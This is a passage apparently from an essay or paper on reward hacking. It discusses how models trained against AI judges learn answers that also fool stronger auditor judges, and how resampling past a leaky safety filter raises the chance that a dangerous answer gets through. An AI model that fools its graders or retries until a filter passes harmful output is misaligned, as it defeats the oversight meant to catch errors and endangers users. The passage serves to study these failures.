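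Using a stronger AI judge as the auditor is cheaper than following up patients, but the same tricks may work on it. *Checking the Checkers* describes models trained with reasoning judges whose answers also fooled the stronger judge meant to check them. If developers add the audit results to the reward, the model can learn to exploit the auditor too.

Ex post adjustment keeps the costs out of training, so the model gets no extra reward for fooling the grader about the most serious errors. The experiments by Yang and colleagues indirectly support this, because scores from a judge kept out of training showed the decline and the training grader's scores did not. However, they didn't test cost weights applied after training, and at strict thresholds in mathematics, training with the penalty worked better than applying a threshold to stated confidence.

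This approach doesn't stop raters from exaggerating the costs, and it can bring back some of the pressure on the grader when the system is in use. Suppose a filter wrongly passes 2% of dangerous answers, and the assistant writes a new answer whenever the filter rejects one. If every answer it can write to some request is dangerous, one gets through about 15% of the time with up to eight attempts, compared with 2% for a single attempt.
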